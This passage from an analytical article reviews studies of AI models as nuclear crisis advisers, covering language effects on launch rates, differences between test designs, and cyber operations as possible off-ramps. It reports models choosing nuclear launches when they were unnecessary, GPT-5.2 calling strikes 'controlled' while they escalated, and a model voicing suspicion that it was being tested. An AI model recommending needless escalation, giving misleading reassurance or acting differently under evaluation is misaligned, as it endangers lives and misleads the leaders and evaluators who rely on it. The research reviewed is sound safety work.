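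The wording of a briefing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

### The language of the prompt

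In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a model gives different nuclear advice in different languages. Nine models advised a fictional nation, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons, while its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory). The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and they said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

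In the most revealing version, Alpha was already far ahead and would win without launching. The table shows how often four of the models launched anyway, with 30 runs in each language.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

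The Claude models and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese than in English, but switching to Japanese had little effect on models that launched almost every time in English. French had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro, so no language is safer for every model.

Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese. The model launched in 37 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent when told to reason in English. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that models learn this in training. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Claude also translated the prompts, which might have introduced other differences.

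Telling Claude Sonnet to write out all of its analysis in English had a similarly large effect. It launched in 40 percent of the English runs when it wasn't told which language to reason in, and in 93 percent with this instruction. A military might well give such an instruction so that officers could check the reasoning, without suspecting that it would change the advice.

### One model, three very different results

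GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01 percent of escalation answers. In Payne's games, it reached the nuclear-use part of the scale for 64 percent of the sides it played. In Touchent's game, it launched at least 93 percent of the time in every language and situation.

The design of the tests probably explains most of this variation. The benchmark named real countries and offered several milder answers. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and the game ran for many turns, so a model had many chances to choose nuclear use. Touchent removed the possibility of retaliation, the threat that makes a nuclear standoff dangerous. None of the three figures is therefore a good estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

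Newer versions have also replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected. They may be more cautious or more aggressive, so the individual rates should not be applied to them. Sensitivity to the setting is a more durable finding because researchers have observed it in several generations of models since at least 2024. Newer models may be harder to test, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Made-up country names such as Alpha and Beta would give a model good reason to suspect a test.

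### Whether the models could choose a cyber operation

None of the three 2026 studies tests whether an AI adviser would recommend a cyber operation instead of a strike. Payne's scale goes from sanctions to military exercises and border incursions without a cyber option. Touchent's goes from a blockade to a limited strike, and he says it is unknown whether his results apply to decisions about cyberattacks.

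The benchmark comes slightly closer, with a scenario in which an unstable regime has acquired material for a nuclear weapon and the middle option is a covert operation to sabotage production, much like Olympic Games. Across all 25 scenarios about stopping another state's nuclear programme, models chose the middle option in 51 to 67 percent of their answers. But the middle option may not be sabotage in the other scenarios, and covert sabotage may not involve hacking. The published example also swaps the labels for "no intervention" and "high intervention", though this does not affect the middle option.

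Jensen and colleagues also repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an option, which let a model suggest something new. Models did so in 12 of 64 answers to escalation questions. Across all topics, these suggestions mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The researchers checked the suggestions for nuclear elements but had no separate category for cyber operations.

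Two older studies did include cyber operations. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. One of their three scenarios began after one nation had carried out a cyberattack on another. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases nations used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results with 12 newer models. Rivera and colleagues class cyberattacks among the more escalatory actions, so a nation that hacked a rival instead of bombing it would still have counted as escalating. Their overall scores are therefore a poor test of the off-ramp theory.

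Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The game offered 21 actions, including cyber operations but no nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose cyber operations more often than GPT-3.5 did, while GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. This is consistent with the two later models substituting cyber operations for force, but they also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Because all three models had the same options, the comparison cannot show that having a cyber option made any of them less aggressive.

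| Study | Was a cyber operation available? | What it shows about substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Yes, one of 27 actions | Little, because a cyberattack counts as escalation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Yes, one of 21 actions | A difference between models, with no group lacking the option |
| Payne | No | Not tested |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, apart from a covert sabotage option in one scenario | Not tested |
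| Touchent | No | Not tested |

Researchers could easily run a direct test by giving current models Valeriano and Jensen's briefing packets, with and without cyber options, and checking whether those options made the models' plans milder, as they did the human plans. They could also hide a note in some packets saying that the target network supports nuclear warning, and count how often the models noticed it.

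### What an adviser might find or miss

The case for an AI adviser is that it can read far more in a night than a president's staff can. It might propose a response nobody in the room had considered, or find an old maintenance report that connects a radar network to nuclear warning. It may also draw on the relevant policies. When Jensen and colleagues let models suggest their own answers, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated.

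But identifying a danger did not always change a model's decision. In another game, Claude described an extremely dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real nuclear attack, but still forecast only another threat, and it lost when GPT-5.2 attacked. A model's list of dangers might therefore be more useful to a president than its recommendation.

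The case against using AI models as advisers is that a model may call a cyber operation low risk without knowing what the target network controls. Many wargame players considered hacking nuclear command low risk, and models could pick up this view because they learn from what people write. GPT-5.2 gave misplaced reassurance in Payne's simulation when it described a set of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited" on the same turn that the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war.

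An example with invented numbers shows how much one missing fact can matter. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the network behind B's coastal radars also carries nuclear warnings. The table shows the chance that each of A's options leads to nuclear use.

| A's option | If the network serves only the radars | If it also carries nuclear warnings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation against the network | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
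| Air strike on the radars | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A model that overlooks the possible connection would report that the cyber operation is four times safer than the air strike. Once the connection is included, the air strike is safer, because bombing the radars on the coast would leave the processing centre inland working. The two options are equally risky when the chance of a connection is about 3 percent. (The air strike would still kill the radar crews, which a president might reasonably count against it.)

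Whether the adviser helps therefore depends on how it handles that 5 percent. If A's files contain evidence about the connection, a model may find it faster than people would. If they don't, the most useful answer is that nobody knows what else the network carries and somebody should find out before the president decides. The benchmark did not let models ask for more information, so its results cannot show how often they would give this answer.

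Asking several models, or one model several times, would reveal some unstable advice, but not a fact missing from the files they were all given. A leader also can't count on simulated advisers to disagree. When Lamparth and colleagues had models act out a team's discussion, the players showed what the researchers called "farcical harmony", and even describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Those models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may argue more convincingly. A president could instead assign one human adviser to challenge any option that a model labels low risk, and allow enough time to do it.
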